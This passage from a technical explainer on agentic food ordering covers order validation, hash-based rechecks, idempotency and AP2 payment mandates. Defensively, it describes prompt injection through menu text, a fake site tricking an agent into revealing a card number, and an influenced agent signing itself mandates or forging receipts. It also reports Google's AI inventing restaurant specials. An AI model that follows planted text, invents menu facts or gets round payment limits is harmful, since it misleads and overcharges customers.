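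Evidence from drive-throughs suggests that sales can be good even when employees often step in to help the AI. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* cites a 2026 report in which mystery shoppers visited Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's. The AI completed 40% of their orders without an employee's help, twice the previous year's rate, so employees still stepped in on most orders. Yet *Taco Bell Put AI in 900 Drive-Thrus* (Small, 2026) reports that sales rose by about 1.5% at Taco Bell restaurants with voice AI.

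That increase came from bigger bills, and the AI never forgets to offer a side dish, so the increase could hide some lost orders. A drive-through also has an employee ready to take over and a customer who has already driven there. Someone using an app can leave more easily, and these reports don't measure how many customers leave because of a validator's questions.

A shop can also reduce the number of questions without weakening its checks by adding catalogue entries for what customers ask for. More real requests then match the catalogue, and the lookup can stay strict. Keefner (2026), in *Conversational AI Drive-Thru*, relays an account that the chicken chain Bojangles added about 550 menu entries for this purpose in the first month of its voice AI.

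### Which fields software may repair

Software can fix some payloads that fail a check without asking the customer, because the fix doesn't change what the payload means. If the customer could object to the change, the software should ask first. For example, it can remove a space from a phone number, but it should ask before replacing sold-out chicken with tofu, because the customer may well mind.

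| Field | Software may | Software must not |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number, postcode | Change the spacing or format | Guess a missing digit |
| Quantity | Turn the word "two" into 2 | Cut 18,000 to 20 |
| Item | Refresh its name from the catalogue | Replace a sold-out dish |
| Options and allergies | Correct capital letters | Drop "no peanuts" because the shop has no such option |
| Prices and total | Recompute them before the customer approves | Change them after the customer approves |
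| Delivery address | Add the country | Choose between two saved addresses |
| Budget | Convert £40 to 4,000 pence | Raise it to fit the order |

The allergy row matters most. If the model writes an option that the shop does not offer, deleting that option lets the payload pass the lookup. This is harmless for a garnish, but deleting "no peanuts" removes the only instruction that protects a customer with a peanut allergy.

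UCP's documentation makes a similar distinction. It labels an error "recoverable" if the agent's side can resolve it by changing its inputs, such as by reformatting a phone number. Two other labels mean the customer must go to the shop's own page. One is for missing information that the shop cannot collect through the agent, such as a delivery slot, and the other is for a complete order that needs the customer's review, such as one above $500.

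The word "recoverable" could mislead a developer, however. UCP advises shops to label sold-out items and undeliverable addresses as recoverable so that the agent's app can show a suitable message or prompt. Its sample procedure is to try to fix every recoverable error and resubmit. A developer who followed this too literally could build an agent that replaces a sold-out dish without asking. The label means that a fix is technically possible, but the developer still has to decide which fixes need the customer's consent.

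### When a correct order becomes wrong

An order can pass every check and still be wrong a few minutes later. Suppose the validator checks the Lotus Kitchen dinner at 7:00 and finds a total of £32.50, which the customer approves at 7:02. At 7:03, couriers become scarce and the delivery fee rises from £3.50 to £11.50. When the agent submits the order at 7:04, the food is the same but the total is £40.50, 50p over the customer's £40 limit.

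In computer security, this kind of fault is called time-of-check to time-of-use, because something changes after software checks it but before software relies on it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) presents the first study of it in agents based on language models, with a benchmark of 66 realistic tasks. The study tested rewriting the prompt, monitoring the data for changes and fusing tools, which presumably means combining the check and the action in one call. All three together reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%. The tasks were not specifically about shopping, but the modest improvement is a reason to put the final check in the shop's own systems.

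The simplest remedy is to repeat the checks just before submission, as `place` does. The budget rule in step 5 stops the £40.50 order. If the delivery fee had risen by only £1, the total of £33.50 would have passed the budget rule, but step 6 would have detected that it differed from the £32.50 the customer approved. A shop might reasonably let an order through if its price has fallen and nothing else has changed.

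The longer an order waits, the more can change. A UCP checkout session lasts six hours unless the shop sets another time, and in that time a kitchen may sell out or close. An agent can also change the price. If it withdraws an unverified claim to a store-card discount, the shop recalculates the price without the discount, and the customer should see the new total before paying.

The fee could still rise between the recheck and the order. Only the shop can prevent this, either by holding the quoted price for a few minutes or by making the final check and accepting the order in a single operation. Adyen offers merchants an optional last check of price or stock before it authorises the payment.

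The payment token can provide a second check. According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, OpenAI sets a maximum charge and an expiry for a one-time payment token, based on what the customer has selected. A token capped at £32.50 should not pay a bill of £40.50. But it would pay for a different dinner at the same price, so it cannot replace the comparison with the approved order.

### Sfiris's architecture

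*A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (Sfiris, 2026) develops rechecking into a full design for the shop's side. When the shop's software decides that an order may proceed, it records the facts the decision relied on, such as the price, stock, delivery terms and spending limit. Just before executing the order, it compares those facts with the current ones. If any have changed, the decision no longer counts and the software must make a new one.

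The comparison uses hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from data, and even a tiny change in the data produces a completely different code. Sfiris uses three, all from the standard SHA-256 function:

```
input hash    = SHA-256(the request and the facts behind it)
result hash   = SHA-256(the decision and its reasons)
decision hash = SHA-256(format and rules, input hash, result hash)
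```

The software first puts the data into a standard form, because listing the same two fees in a different order would otherwise change the hash. It then authenticates the decision hash with a digital signature or a shared secret key, so the recipient can check where the decision came from.

For the Lotus Kitchen dinner, the record would include a hash of the £3.50 delivery fee. At 7:04 the hash of the current fee would not match, so the shop would make a new decision and block the order because £40.50 is over the limit. Sfiris also requires the software to check the order before the payment, so a sold-out bowl would stop the order before anyone contacted the payment provider.

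Sfiris tested a small open-source version on eight scenarios. Seven began with an action that the software correctly permitted, after which one fact changed:

- the price rose or fell before checkout
- a promotion no longer applied
- the item sold out
- the total exceeded the customer's spending limit
- the evidence for a product claim disappeared
- a delivery promise went out of date
- the return policy no longer allowed the request

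The software stopped the old decision in all seven scenarios. It then blocked six of the actions and required another check for the out-of-date delivery promise. In the eighth, a decision to block an action came in a program object built to return a different answer on a second read. The software read it once, kept its own copy and continued to block the action.

Sfiris then ran five tests, each with one safeguard removed. Without the comparison of facts, an order went through after its price had changed. Without the private copy, the two-faced object turned "blocked" into "allowed". When the software stopped checking which channel a decision was for, it accepted a decision meant for the product feed as permission to use a tool. When it stopped comparing the decision with the live request, it accepted decisions made for another customer, action or order. The last test removed the rule that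 refusing a model-written claim also rules out any rewording of it. A reworded version of a refused claim then became usable, as if the shop had rejected "peanut-free" and then let the agent write "safe for nut allergies".

These results show that the code does what Sfiris designed it to do. They are weak evidence that the design would work in a real shop, because Sfiris wrote the software, rules, scenarios and expected answers, and used synthetic data. A hash comparison is also almost certain to detect a change in a fact it covers. Sfiris acknowledges that the tests do not measure how often the system would miss bad orders or block good ones, how fast it runs, or how it handles many simultaneous orders. The design also cannot detect a wrong price in the catalogue and would protect that price from changes as if it were correct.

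A real shop would have to decide which facts to include, a harder question that the scenarios leave open. If Lotus Kitchen left out the delivery fee, the rise to £11.50 would go unnoticed. If it included the exact number of avocados, any other customer's order for an avocado bowl would invalidate this one. The shop would do better to record only whether enough avocado remains.

Sfiris adds that more blocked orders can mean better detection, and recommends counting blocked orders separately from technical failures. Otherwise, a manager who saw only a falling completion rate might switch off a check that was working.

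### How Alexa+ places a food order

Amazon's interface for Alexa+ handles a food order in separate stages. Alexa+ first creates a purchase, which contains one cart, the delivery details and perhaps a payment method. It can then add, change or remove dishes without charging anyone. The food-ordering service next calculates the full bill and lists any problems for a preview. Only the last operation, `SubmitPurchase`, places the order.

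Amazon's instructions allow Alexa+ to submit an order only after the preview shows no problems and the customer has explicitly confirmed. Alexa+ should also request a new preview after any change to the tip, address or payment method. It can cancel a purchase through the interface before submission but not afterwards, so the preview is the last easy chance to catch a mistake.

The stages do not by themselves prevent the £40.50 dinner. The documented fields of a `SubmitPurchase` request contain only the purchase's identifier, with no total and no hash of what the customer saw. If the fee rises between the preview and the submission, the request does not show that the customer approved £32.50. The service would have to save the total from the last preview, compare it with the current one and return an error if they differ.

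Amazon also warns that `SubmitPurchase` is not idempotent. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once, as with cancelling a purchase. Submitting a purchase twice may create two orders.

### Submitting an order only once

Duplicate orders can occur even when every component works as intended. Suppose Lotus Kitchen accepts the dinner order, but the connection drops before its reply reaches the agent's software. The software cannot determine whether the order or the reply was lost. Retrying could get the customer two dinners for £65, while not retrying could leave them with none.

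The usual way to prevent duplicate orders is an idempotency key, a unique code that the software attaches to an order and sends again with every retry. When the shop's system receives a key it has already processed, it returns the earlier result instead of creating a second order. Shopify requires such a key when an agent completes or cancels a checkout.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes as a joint standard from Stripe, OpenAI and Meta, also uses these keys. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* tells merchants to test them before launch. Repeating a request with the same key must return the same result, and reusing the key with different contents must return an error. The second test is especially useful with a language model, which might rewrite the payload when it retries and put avocado in both bowls. The shop then rejects the changed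 order, so the agent does not mistake the earlier receipt for approval of it.

Ordinary software should create the key when the customer approves the order, and save it before the first attempt. A model might generate a new key for each call, and the shop could then treat a retry as a separate order. The software should also check the outcome of the first attempt before it rechecks any prices. Otherwise it might detect a higher delivery fee, ask the customer to approve a "new" order and send it under a new key when the restaurant is already preparing the first one.

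Where the interface has no such key, the software can look for the order before it tries again. For instance, Alexa+ can search a customer's active orders, although an order the restaurant is still processing might not appear yet. If the software cannot establish what happened, it should take no further action on the order and tell the customer.

A key identifies one approved order, so it does not prevent a duplicate if the customer forgets the first dinner and asks for another, or if two agents each order the same dinner. The shop could still notice two identical dinners ordered for the same address within a few minutes and ask whether the customer wants both.

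## Restricting the agent to retrieved content

The validator's catalogue lookup catches a dish that Lotus Kitchen does not sell, but the agent may already have offered it to the customer. A wider restriction also covers the conversation, so that the agent may offer, describe and order only what the software retrieved for the current request. A dish from the model's training data or last week's order is allowed only if the software finds it on tonight's menu.

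False menu information causes trouble even when nobody orders through the AI. Landymore reports in *Local Restaurant Exhausted as Google AI Keeps Telling Customers About Daily Specials* that the restaurant Stefanina's asked customers to stop asking Google's AI about its menu. The AI had been telling them about specials that did not exist, and the restaurant refused to honour them.

### Three versions of the restriction

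The simplest restriction is an instruction in the prompt, such as "offer only dishes from the menu below". It applies to everything the agent writes and makes the agent less likely to invent a dish. Code cannot enforce the instruction, though, so the agent can still invent one.

A closed list is stricter than a catalogue lookup, which accepts any dish on the menu, including one that the model guessed and the software never retrieved. With a closed list, the software records the identifiers of the dishes and options that retrieval returned, and rejects any payload that contains any other identifier. Code can enforce this fully because it only has to check whether each identifier is on the list. The developer can also put the list in the schema, so that constrained decoding enforces it. A list of what was available when the order was placed would have blocked the unavailable options that models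 accepted in Li's OrderBench.

But a closed list controls only the payload. It would not have helped Stefanina's, where the false information was in the AI's replies. For those, a developer needs a claim check, which looks for a retrieved source for each factual statement. Code can do part of this, such as comparing a stated price of £14.50 for a bowl with the price field. Checking a claim that the sauce is mild and nut-free requires judging whether the menu's description supports it. In practice, a second model often does this, and it can make its own mistakes.

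| Version | What it covers | Can code enforce it? | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | Offers, descriptions and orders | No | An invented special |
| Closed list | Orders | Yes | A false description of a real dish |
| Claim check | Offers and descriptions | For prices and other structured fields, but not for free text | A claim copied from a wrong menu entry |

Developers can reduce the free text that needs checking by having ordinary software display the facts. Google's food-ordering service, for example, can send a suggested dish as fields with its menu identifier, name and base price, so the restaurant's app can show the price from the menu without relying on the model to repeat it.

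### How retrieval finds a dish

Joshi's *Building a Smart Café Menu Ordering Agent* describes a small retrieval system for a café. The code first builds an index by joining each item's name, description and category into one text, which an embedding model turns into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

When a customer writes, the same model turns the message into a vector q, and the code compares it with the vector d of each item:

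```
similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (length of q × length of d)
```

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The code keeps the three items with the highest scores and puts their names, descriptions and prices in the prompt, along with the customer's message. The model writes an order in JSON, and the code then looks up each item on the menu.

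Joshi's prompt omits availability, allergens and identifiers, so the model cannot exclude a sold-out muffin. It can answer a question about nuts only if the item's description mentions them.

The Lotus Kitchen request also shows a weakness of similarity search. The customer's message contains the word "peanuts", so the search may rank satay dishes highly even though the customer has ruled out peanuts. A developer would do better to search for what the customer wants and apply the exclusions in code.

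### When the search misses the right dish

Suppose the customer adds miso soup, which Lotus Kitchen sells as "shiro broth". The search might score hot and sour soup at 0.62, noodle soup at 0.58, pumpkin soup at 0.55 and shiro broth at 0.51 (these numbers are invented). If the search passes only the top three results to the model, it leaves out the right dish.

The closed list stops the model from ordering miso soup from memory, but the model can still order hot and sour soup instead, which is on the list and in the catalogue. The agent can also tell the customer that Lotus Kitchen has no miso soup, which is false and loses the restaurant a sale. A minimum similarity score would help if the customer asked for something unrelated to the menu, but it doesn't help here because hot and sour soup is similar to miso soup.

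The agent should say that it did not find miso soup, then search again using different words or show the customer all the soups. It can say that the restaurant doesn't sell a dish only if it has the complete menu. The software can help by labelling the results, for instance as "3 of 40 dishes". Returning ten dishes would have caught the broth, but it would also have made the prompt longer and included more similar dishes for the model to confuse.

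### How Google's service bounds the agent

Google's Food Ordering AI Agent takes orders by voice and text. In January, Google Cloud (2026) and the pizza chain Papa Johns announced that the chain was the first partner for an expanded version. The agent largely avoids the miso soup problem because it is given the menu at the start of the conversation, which is practical for one restaurant but not for Walmart's whole catalogue.

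Google Cloud's *Food Ordering AI Agent concepts* describes three records that set the agent's limits. A brand record holds the settings that all of a chain's restaurants share. A store record gives one restaurant's time zone, opening hours and "dayparts", such as breakfast and lunch. A menu record lists one store's dishes and every permitted choice.

The restaurant's app must specify a store for every conversation and can also specify a daypart, which determines the menu, according to Google Cloud's technical reference page *Method*. In text mode, the software supplies the store details and menus on the first turn and omits them afterwards to keep the input short. If the store is closed, the service can end the conversation and return the opening hours.

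Each dish on the menu has an identifier and may have groups of options with a minimum and maximum number of choices. For example, Lotus Kitchen could let customers add avocado to a bowl at most once, and could offer the bowl only at dinner or only for delivery. The app can also send the customer's past orders, which helps with requests such as "the same as last Friday". Under the restriction, the software can use those orders only to learn what the customer liked, and must still find each dish on tonight's menu.

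### When an entry is out of date

A restaurant cannot edit a menu in Google's service. Google Cloud's *Integrating menu data using the Food Ordering AI Agent API* tells restaurants to create a complete new menu whenever a price, option or availability changes, and the agent uses the most recently created one. If Lotus Kitchen runs out of avocado at 6:50 and nobody uploads a new menu, the agent will still offer avocado at 7:00. The newest menu may also contain old data. If a script uploads yesterday's export at 7:05, the agent will go back to using yesterday's prices.

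If a restaurant omits a dish's status, the service marks the dish as available. Failing open in this way is defensible for stock, because most dishes are usually available and a later check can catch the exceptions. When the restaurant's till rejects an order, the app can send the agent the identifiers of the affected dishes and a message such as "out of stock", which the agent can pass on to the customer.

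But a till cannot detect a changed recipe. If the kitchen switches to a sauce that contains peanuts, the dish keeps its name, price and identifier, so the order passes every check. Rejecting menus more than a day old would not reliably prevent this, because a menu created this morning can still list last month's ingredients. The kitchen has to address the problem. The Food Standards Agency's *Allergen Information for Non-Prepacked Foods*, guidance from 2025 for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, recommends checking regularly whether ingredients have changed, asking suppliers to report allergen changes and minimising last-minute substitutions.

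### When the menu has no information about peanuts

Suppose the menu entry for the Lotus Kitchen bowl reads "rice, greens and house sauce", and the customer asks whether the sauce contains peanuts. Because the entry doesn't mention peanuts, a model could easily answer "no, it doesn't". The retrieved content supports only the answer that the menu does not list the sauce's ingredients.

A data format can make this gap visible or hide it. The dish records in Google Cloud's *Resource* and Amazon's interface for Alexa+ have a free-text description but no field for allergens. Under Deliveroo's *Menu API Guidelines*, by contrast, a restaurant enters `no_allergens` if a dish contains none of the allergens on Deliveroo's list, and leaves the field empty if the information is unavailable.

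Even `no_allergens` doesn't rule out the same allergens everywhere, because Deliveroo's list varies by country. Every list includes peanuts, but sesame is on the British list and not on Singapore's, so in Singapore the code doesn't show whether an item is safe for a customer with a sesame allergy.

British restaurants must tell customers if they have used any of 14 allergens, including peanuts, as an ingredient. Lotus Kitchen should therefore know the answer even if its online menu doesn't contain it. The Food Standards Agency advises businesses without accurate allergen information online to tell customers how else to get it, such as by telephone, and to ask whether they need it before taking the order. It tells staff not to guess about ingredients beyond the 14. An agent should not guess about any ingredient, and should hold the order until the restaurant replies.

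As an exception to this restriction, the agent should be free to use outside knowledge to raise a safety concern, but not to dismiss one. For example, the model probably knows from its training that satay sauce usually contains peanuts, and withholding this because the menu doesn't mention it could harm a customer with a peanut allergy.

A dinner with a complete ingredient list can still be unsafe, because peanuts from another dish can get into it in the kitchen. The agency also advises that the person preparing the food receive the customer's requirements in writing and confirm that they have understood them. The agent should therefore keep "no peanuts" in the order even when the menu lists none.

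### When the page omits a charge

Suppose Lotus Kitchen's page lists the two bowls at £27.50 in total and adds only that "delivery and service charges apply". Even after reading the whole page, the agent cannot tell whether the dinner costs less than £40. If the page listed a maximum of £8 for these charges, the agent could calculate that the total would be at most £35.50 and proceed.

de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, measured how often merchants leave such gaps. Most shopping benchmarks give the same task to different agents, but this one keeps the task fixed and varies the merchant. It covers whether an agent can get into the merchant's site, whether the published terms let it decide on a purchase, and what could later prove the terms it saw.

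The researchers give each of the customer's conditions one of three states. A condition is determinate if the merchant's own pages settle it, indeterminate if the agent can read the pages but they don't settle it, and unknown if the agent could not read them. If the pages say only "Charges apply", the £40 limit is indeterminate. A determinate condition can still fail, as when the customer wants a refund and the pages clearly say "no refunds". The agent can accept an offer only if every condition is determinate and met, but it can decline an offer if a single condition clearly fails.

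In September 2026 the team assessed four large merchants against seven conditions, including the item, the total and the cancellation or return terms. Three refused automated visitors that identified themselves. For those three, an AI assistant read the pages in a person's ordinary browser, and the person approved each step. The table shows the results once the pages were readable.

| Merchant | Conditions settled, out of 7 | Main gaps |
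|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6 | Two pages disagreed about what a cancellation refunds |
| Resort | 6 | The nightly rate came with no information about tax |
| Subscription with hardware | 3 | No hardware price, shipping or tax before the order pages |
| Hotel | 5 | A nightly fee appeared for some dates but not the chosen ones, and the cancellation terms came only with the booking |

The agent could not confirm that any of the four offers met the customer's conditions. It could rule out the resort without knowing the total, because the cancellation rule was clear and did not meet the customer's requirement. Before purchase, the agent's own record was the only evidence of what the merchants had displayed.

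A larger test covered 330 merchants with online stores, nearly all of them retailers. The task was to buy one item for delivery to a New York address, with a budget 25% above the displayed price. The test used fixed rules, not a language model, to judge the pages. For the simpler of two automated visitors, the full total could be determined at only 18 merchants. It could not be determined at 178, because tax was missing at 137 and shipping at 41. The remaining 134 could not be classified under the rules, often because the visitor could not read a page.

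The figure of 18 probably overstates the problem. The rules counted the total as open whenever a page mentioned tax without giving a rate or an amount, and they did not look up published rates. New York City's sales tax is just under 9%, which would often fit within the 25% allowance. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues leave open whether an agent may use such outside knowledge. An official tax table seems a good source, and an agent that retrieved one would still be within the restriction. An AI model also rechecked 192 of the verdicts on costs, delivery and returns. It agreed with 85% of the passes but only 57% of the failures. When it disagreed with a failure, it was often because the rules had missed a term that the page stated.

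British shop prices normally include tax, so Lotus Kitchen's listed prices are more likely to leave out delivery and service charges. The agent can usually find these by requesting a total from the shop's checkout before the customer approves anything, and that total also counts as retrieved content. The researchers stopped before checkout because adding an item to a basket can reserve scarce stock. An agent comparing ten restaurants has the same reason to avoid starting a checkout at each one.

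Pages that an agent cannot read are a separate problem. Among 555 sites of merchants that two payment processors name as clients, 105 (18.9%) had a home page that neither automated visitor could read. The rate was 29.2% for retail sites. The researchers scored each merchant by the weighted share of tests it passed, counting only tests with a verdict. The hotel, as the automated visitors saw it, and the subscription service both scored 50, so an agent that ranked shops by what it managed to read would treat them as equal. But the tests with a verdict made up only 15% of the total weight for the hotel, compared with 90% for the subscription service. Depending on the missing results, the hotel's true score could be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5, and the subscription service's from 45 to 55.

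The study is a pilot, and its results for the four merchants come from one visit to each. The AI assistant that judged those visits had also helped write the criteria, and the researchers' company has a commercial interest in assessing merchants. The researchers do not claim that the gaps cause failed purchases or disputes. Still, the omissions are easy to recognise, and a merchant could fix most of them by adding a sentence to a page.

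### Retrieved text is data

The agent must treat everything that retrieval returns as information about the shop, not as instructions. Instructions come from the customer and the agent's operator. If the menu's description of the bowl reads "best with our mango pudding", the agent may mention the pudding but must not add it to the order. A line such as "minimum order £15" affects what the agent can do, but only as a fact about which orders the restaurant accepts. If the customer wants £12 worth of food, the agent should explain the minimum and ask what to do, not add a dish to reach it.

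A language model receives its instructions, the customer's message and the menu as one sequence of tokens, so it has no firm internal boundary between them. Retrieved text influences the model even in normal use. For example, Google Cloud advises restaurants to give different products distinct names to "steer the agent" towards telling them apart. Text planted in a page can also steer an agent. A signature on the order does not prevent this because, as de Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out, payment protocols sign the transaction and not the decision that led to it.

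The software around the model therefore has to enforce the boundary. The budget, delivery address and allergies should come from the customer's messages or account settings, in fields that retrieved text cannot change. An £80 banquet would then fail the £40 budget check, whatever text had led the model to choose it. The software can also withhold text that the model doesn't need. In Google's service, for instance, a restaurant can attach labels to a menu for its own use, and these don't affect the agent's behaviour.

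## Limits on what the agent may buy and spend

An agent that offers only dishes from tonight's menu can still order ten of them or choose a restaurant the customer never mentioned. Preventing this requires limits on the agent's authority. These are rules, set before the agent acts, that separate the orders it may place by itself from those it must drop or take back to the customer.

### Access, permission and wishes

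What an agent can buy may differ from what the customer has allowed, and both may differ from what the customer would want. The agent's access depends on its credentials, such as a card number, a payment token or a login to the customer's account. An agent that holds a card with £2,000 of credit left can spend £2,000. Its permission depends on what the customer has said, which for the Lotus Kitchen dinner includes keeping the total under £40. The customer's wishes also cover things that nobody mentioned, such as eating tonight rather than tomorrow.

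| Order | Does the agent have access? | Does it have permission? | Would the customer want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bowls for £32.50, paid with the card | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same bowls plus a £6 pudding, for £38.50 | Yes | Arguably | Probably not |
| The same bowls for £40.50, after the delivery fee rises | Yes | No | Quite possibly |
| A £38 set meal the customer has just asked for, when the agent's token stops at £32.50 | No | Yes | Yes |

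Software can fully control what an agent has access to. It can check what the customer has permitted only if someone has written that down in a form that code can evaluate, and no list will cover all of a customer's wishes. A developer should therefore start by limiting the agent's access to what the customer has permitted. If the agent holds a token capped at £40 instead of the card number, it cannot spend £60 even when the model makes a mistake about the budget. This also protects the customer from fraud. Bretton Auerbach, a startup founder, told CBS News that a fake website could get an agent to hand over a card number just by displaying a request for it in large type.

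A restaurant or a bank should enforce limits in software that the model cannot change. Stating the budget in the prompt is weaker, because it influences the model's choices but does not prevent the model from overspending.

### Where each limit takes effect

The customer can limit six things about an order, and different companies are in a position to enforce each limit.

| Limit | For the Lotus Kitchen dinner | Who can enforce it |
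|---|---|---|
| Amount | Under £40 in all | The wallet, card network or card issuer |
| Shop | Lotus Kitchen only | The wallet, card network or card issuer; the restaurant |
| Item | Two bowls, one of them with avocado | The restaurant; the agent's operator |
| Time | Before 8:00 tonight | Anyone who checks the order or the payment |
| Number of orders | One | Whoever keeps count |
| Tools | Read the menu and fill a basket, but not pay | Whoever provides the tools |

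A card payment identifies the shop and the amount, so the payment companies can check both but little else. Merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Enforcing an item limit is therefore mostly up to the restaurant, which profits from the sale, and the agent's operator, whose model may have made the mistake.

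The amount limit and the item limit also work better together, because an agent with only an amount limit could spend £39 on puddings, and one with only an item limit could buy the right two bowls but pay a £30 delivery charge.

### Leaving out the power to pay

The simplest way to enforce a limit on an agent is to leave out the tool it would need to exceed it. The company storekit, which runs ordering pages for restaurants, lets outside agents use its shops through two sets of tools, one for agents in the customer's browser and one for assistants running elsewhere. According to storekit's *Ordering Agents Overview*, an agent can read the menu, add items to a basket, change quantities and choose how the customer will receive the order. It cannot pay, because neither set includes a checkout tool. The customer reviews the basket and pays on the restaurant's page. If an assistant built the basket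 remotely, it gets a link to that page to give the customer.

The tools also cannot access customer accounts, saved addresses or past orders, so a planted instruction cannot use them to extract someone's address. They cannot edit a menu or read the restaurant's queue of orders either.

storekit uses a second, weaker kind of control as well. It labels the tools that only read information, so that "a well-behaved client" can use those freely and ask the customer before changing the basket. An agent's developer can ignore the label, whereas a developer who wants the agent to pay through these tools has nothing to call.

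The missing tool does not block every route to a purchase. An agent that can operate the customer's browser could presumably press the payment button itself. Filling a basket can also cause trouble, even without a purchase, as The RealReal found when people used Meta's agent to hold items. The arrangement is little trouble for a customer ordering dinner, who is usually available to press the button. It is less useful for a task such as buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale, when the customer may be asleep.

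### Roles in the Agent Payments Protocol

An agent that buys while the customer is away needs authority to pay, and the shop and the payment companies need a way to check the limits on that authority. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open standard for this. In April 2026 Google gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for secure logins. A working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing it further, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026).

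Version 0.2 added purchases without the customer present, for cases such as items that sell out quickly, as The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* explains. The UCP edition dated 25 August 2026 still builds on this version. A version number below 1.0 usually means a standard may still change in ways that break existing software.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles:

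- The shopping agent finds products, builds the order and carries out the purchase.
- The merchant, here Lotus Kitchen, sets the final terms and fulfils the order.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the payment token.
- The merchant's payment processor takes the payment.
- The trusted surface is a screen that shows the customer what they are authorising and obtains their consent.

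The shopping agent normally uses a language model, and the merchant, the credential provider and the payment processor may use one too, but the trusted surface must not. Every role must also validate in deterministic code, even if it uses a model for everything else. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* bases these rules on the assumption that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains instructions that change its behaviour. The protocol therefore treats every language model, including the customer's own agent, as a potential attacker.

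One company may play several or all of these roles. An agent's operator could also supply the wallet and the trusted surface, and would then be checking its own agent's payments. Version 0.2 permits this if the operator meets the duties of each role, so a customer who wants an independent check has to find out who runs the wallet.

### Mandates and who checks them

The protocol uses two mandates. A checkout mandate authorises what the agent buys, and a payment mandate authorises the payment. Either can be open, setting limits that the final order must meet, or closed, covering one final order.

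If the customer is present, they see and approve the closed mandates. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes the process, which for the Lotus Kitchen dinner would go as follows:

1. The agent fills a basket, and Lotus Kitchen returns a signed checkout with the two bowls and the total of £32.50.
2. The agent writes a checkout mandate and a payment mandate for this checkout, and passes them to the trusted surface.
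3. The trusted surface displays them. The customer approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. Lotus Kitchen checks the checkout mandate against the current basket and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. The processor and the restaurant each return a receipt.

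Both mandates contain a hash of the signed checkout. If someone stole the payment mandate and attached it to a different dinner order, the hashes would not match.

If the customer will be away, the agent must first repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the customer must confirm. The trusted surface then signs open mandates, which contain the limits and the agent's public key (a code anyone can use to check signatures made with the agent's private key). After building an order, the agent signs closed mandates with its private key and presents them with the open ones. A thief who copied the open mandates could not use them without the private key.

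| Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|
| Lotus Kitchen | The signatures on the checkout mandate, whether this is the checkout it signed, and the limits on shop and items |
| Credential provider and, if it takes part, the card network | The signatures on the payment mandate, and the limits on the payment, such as amount and payee |
| Payment processor | Whether the token belongs to this checkout |

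Only Lotus Kitchen compares the dishes with the customer's limits before the sale. If its software skipped that step, the payment companies would not notice, because they check hashes of the order and not the dishes in it. The mandates and receipts could reveal the error afterwards.

The customer may sign an open mandate with a key tied to a credential that their bank issued. AP2 lets the agent's operator sign with its own key instead, and the restaurant then relies on the operator to have asked the customer. The operator must keep this key where the agent cannot reach it. Otherwise an agent under an attacker's influence could sign itself a new mandate for £400.

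UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* adds two requirements. When a shop and an agent's platform agree to use mandates for a purchase, neither may switch back to an ordinary checkout, so the agent cannot use one to avoid its limits. The shop must also confirm that the items and total in the mandate match the current checkout. If the delivery fee rises after the customer has approved a total of £32.50, the totals differ and the approval is no longer valid.

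### Expiry, reuse and calling the customer back

An open mandate is a standing permission, so the longer it lasts, the more it can be misused. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, but the expiry field is optional, so a careless operator could issue a mandate that never expires. The sample mandates in AP2's documentation last one hour, which would be enough to order dinner, but an agent waiting for a pair of shoes to fall below $100 might need a month. For these longer tasks, AP2 advises operators to let customers manage their active mandates and to notify them of what the agent does.

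An agent could use an open mandate meant for one dinner to buy two. Suppose it signs closed mandates for two identical Lotus Kitchen orders under the same open mandate. Each order has the right bowls and costs £32.50, so each passes when the restaurant and the wallet check it on its own, and the customer pays £65. To prevent this, the protocol forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again until it receives a receipt rejecting the earlier attempt.

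This rule relies on the shopping agent to comply, although the protocol treats that agent as a potential attacker. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may reject a second overlapping mandate, but version 0.2 does not require them to. The protection is sound if the operator keeps the agent's private key in ordinary code that will not sign twice, which AP2 suggests as one way to implement the rule. Operators must also protect the receipts from the model, since a model that could forge a rejection could get a second signature. As a precaution, the wallet should still keep its own count, because it receives both requests.

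When a check fails, the error code determines what happens next. A forged or altered mandate produces `invalid_credential`, and a mandate that does not authorise the order produces `invalid_mandate`. Both end the attempt. The code `unresolved_constraint` means that the verifier does not recognise one of the limits or cannot tell whether the order meets it. The customer can then approve the closed mandates in person, as they would for an order that was not placed in their absence. A merchant can also require this approval when the request is too vague to match to a particular product. Verifiers must treat any limit they do not recognise as failed, so that an old system cannot ignore a new limit and let the order through.

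### The Lotus Kitchen limits as an open mandate

The two mandates below express most of the dinner request in the protocol's format. They are simplified, with words in place of the key, the hash and the times. They assume that Lotus Kitchen's catalogue has separate identifiers for bowls with and without avocado.

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
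     "allowed": [{"id": "lotus", "name": "Lotus Kitchen"}]},
    {"type": "checkout.line_items",
     "items": [
       {"id": "first-bowl", "quantity": 1,
        "acceptable_items": [
          {"id": "bowl-avocado", "title": "Bowl with avocado"}]},
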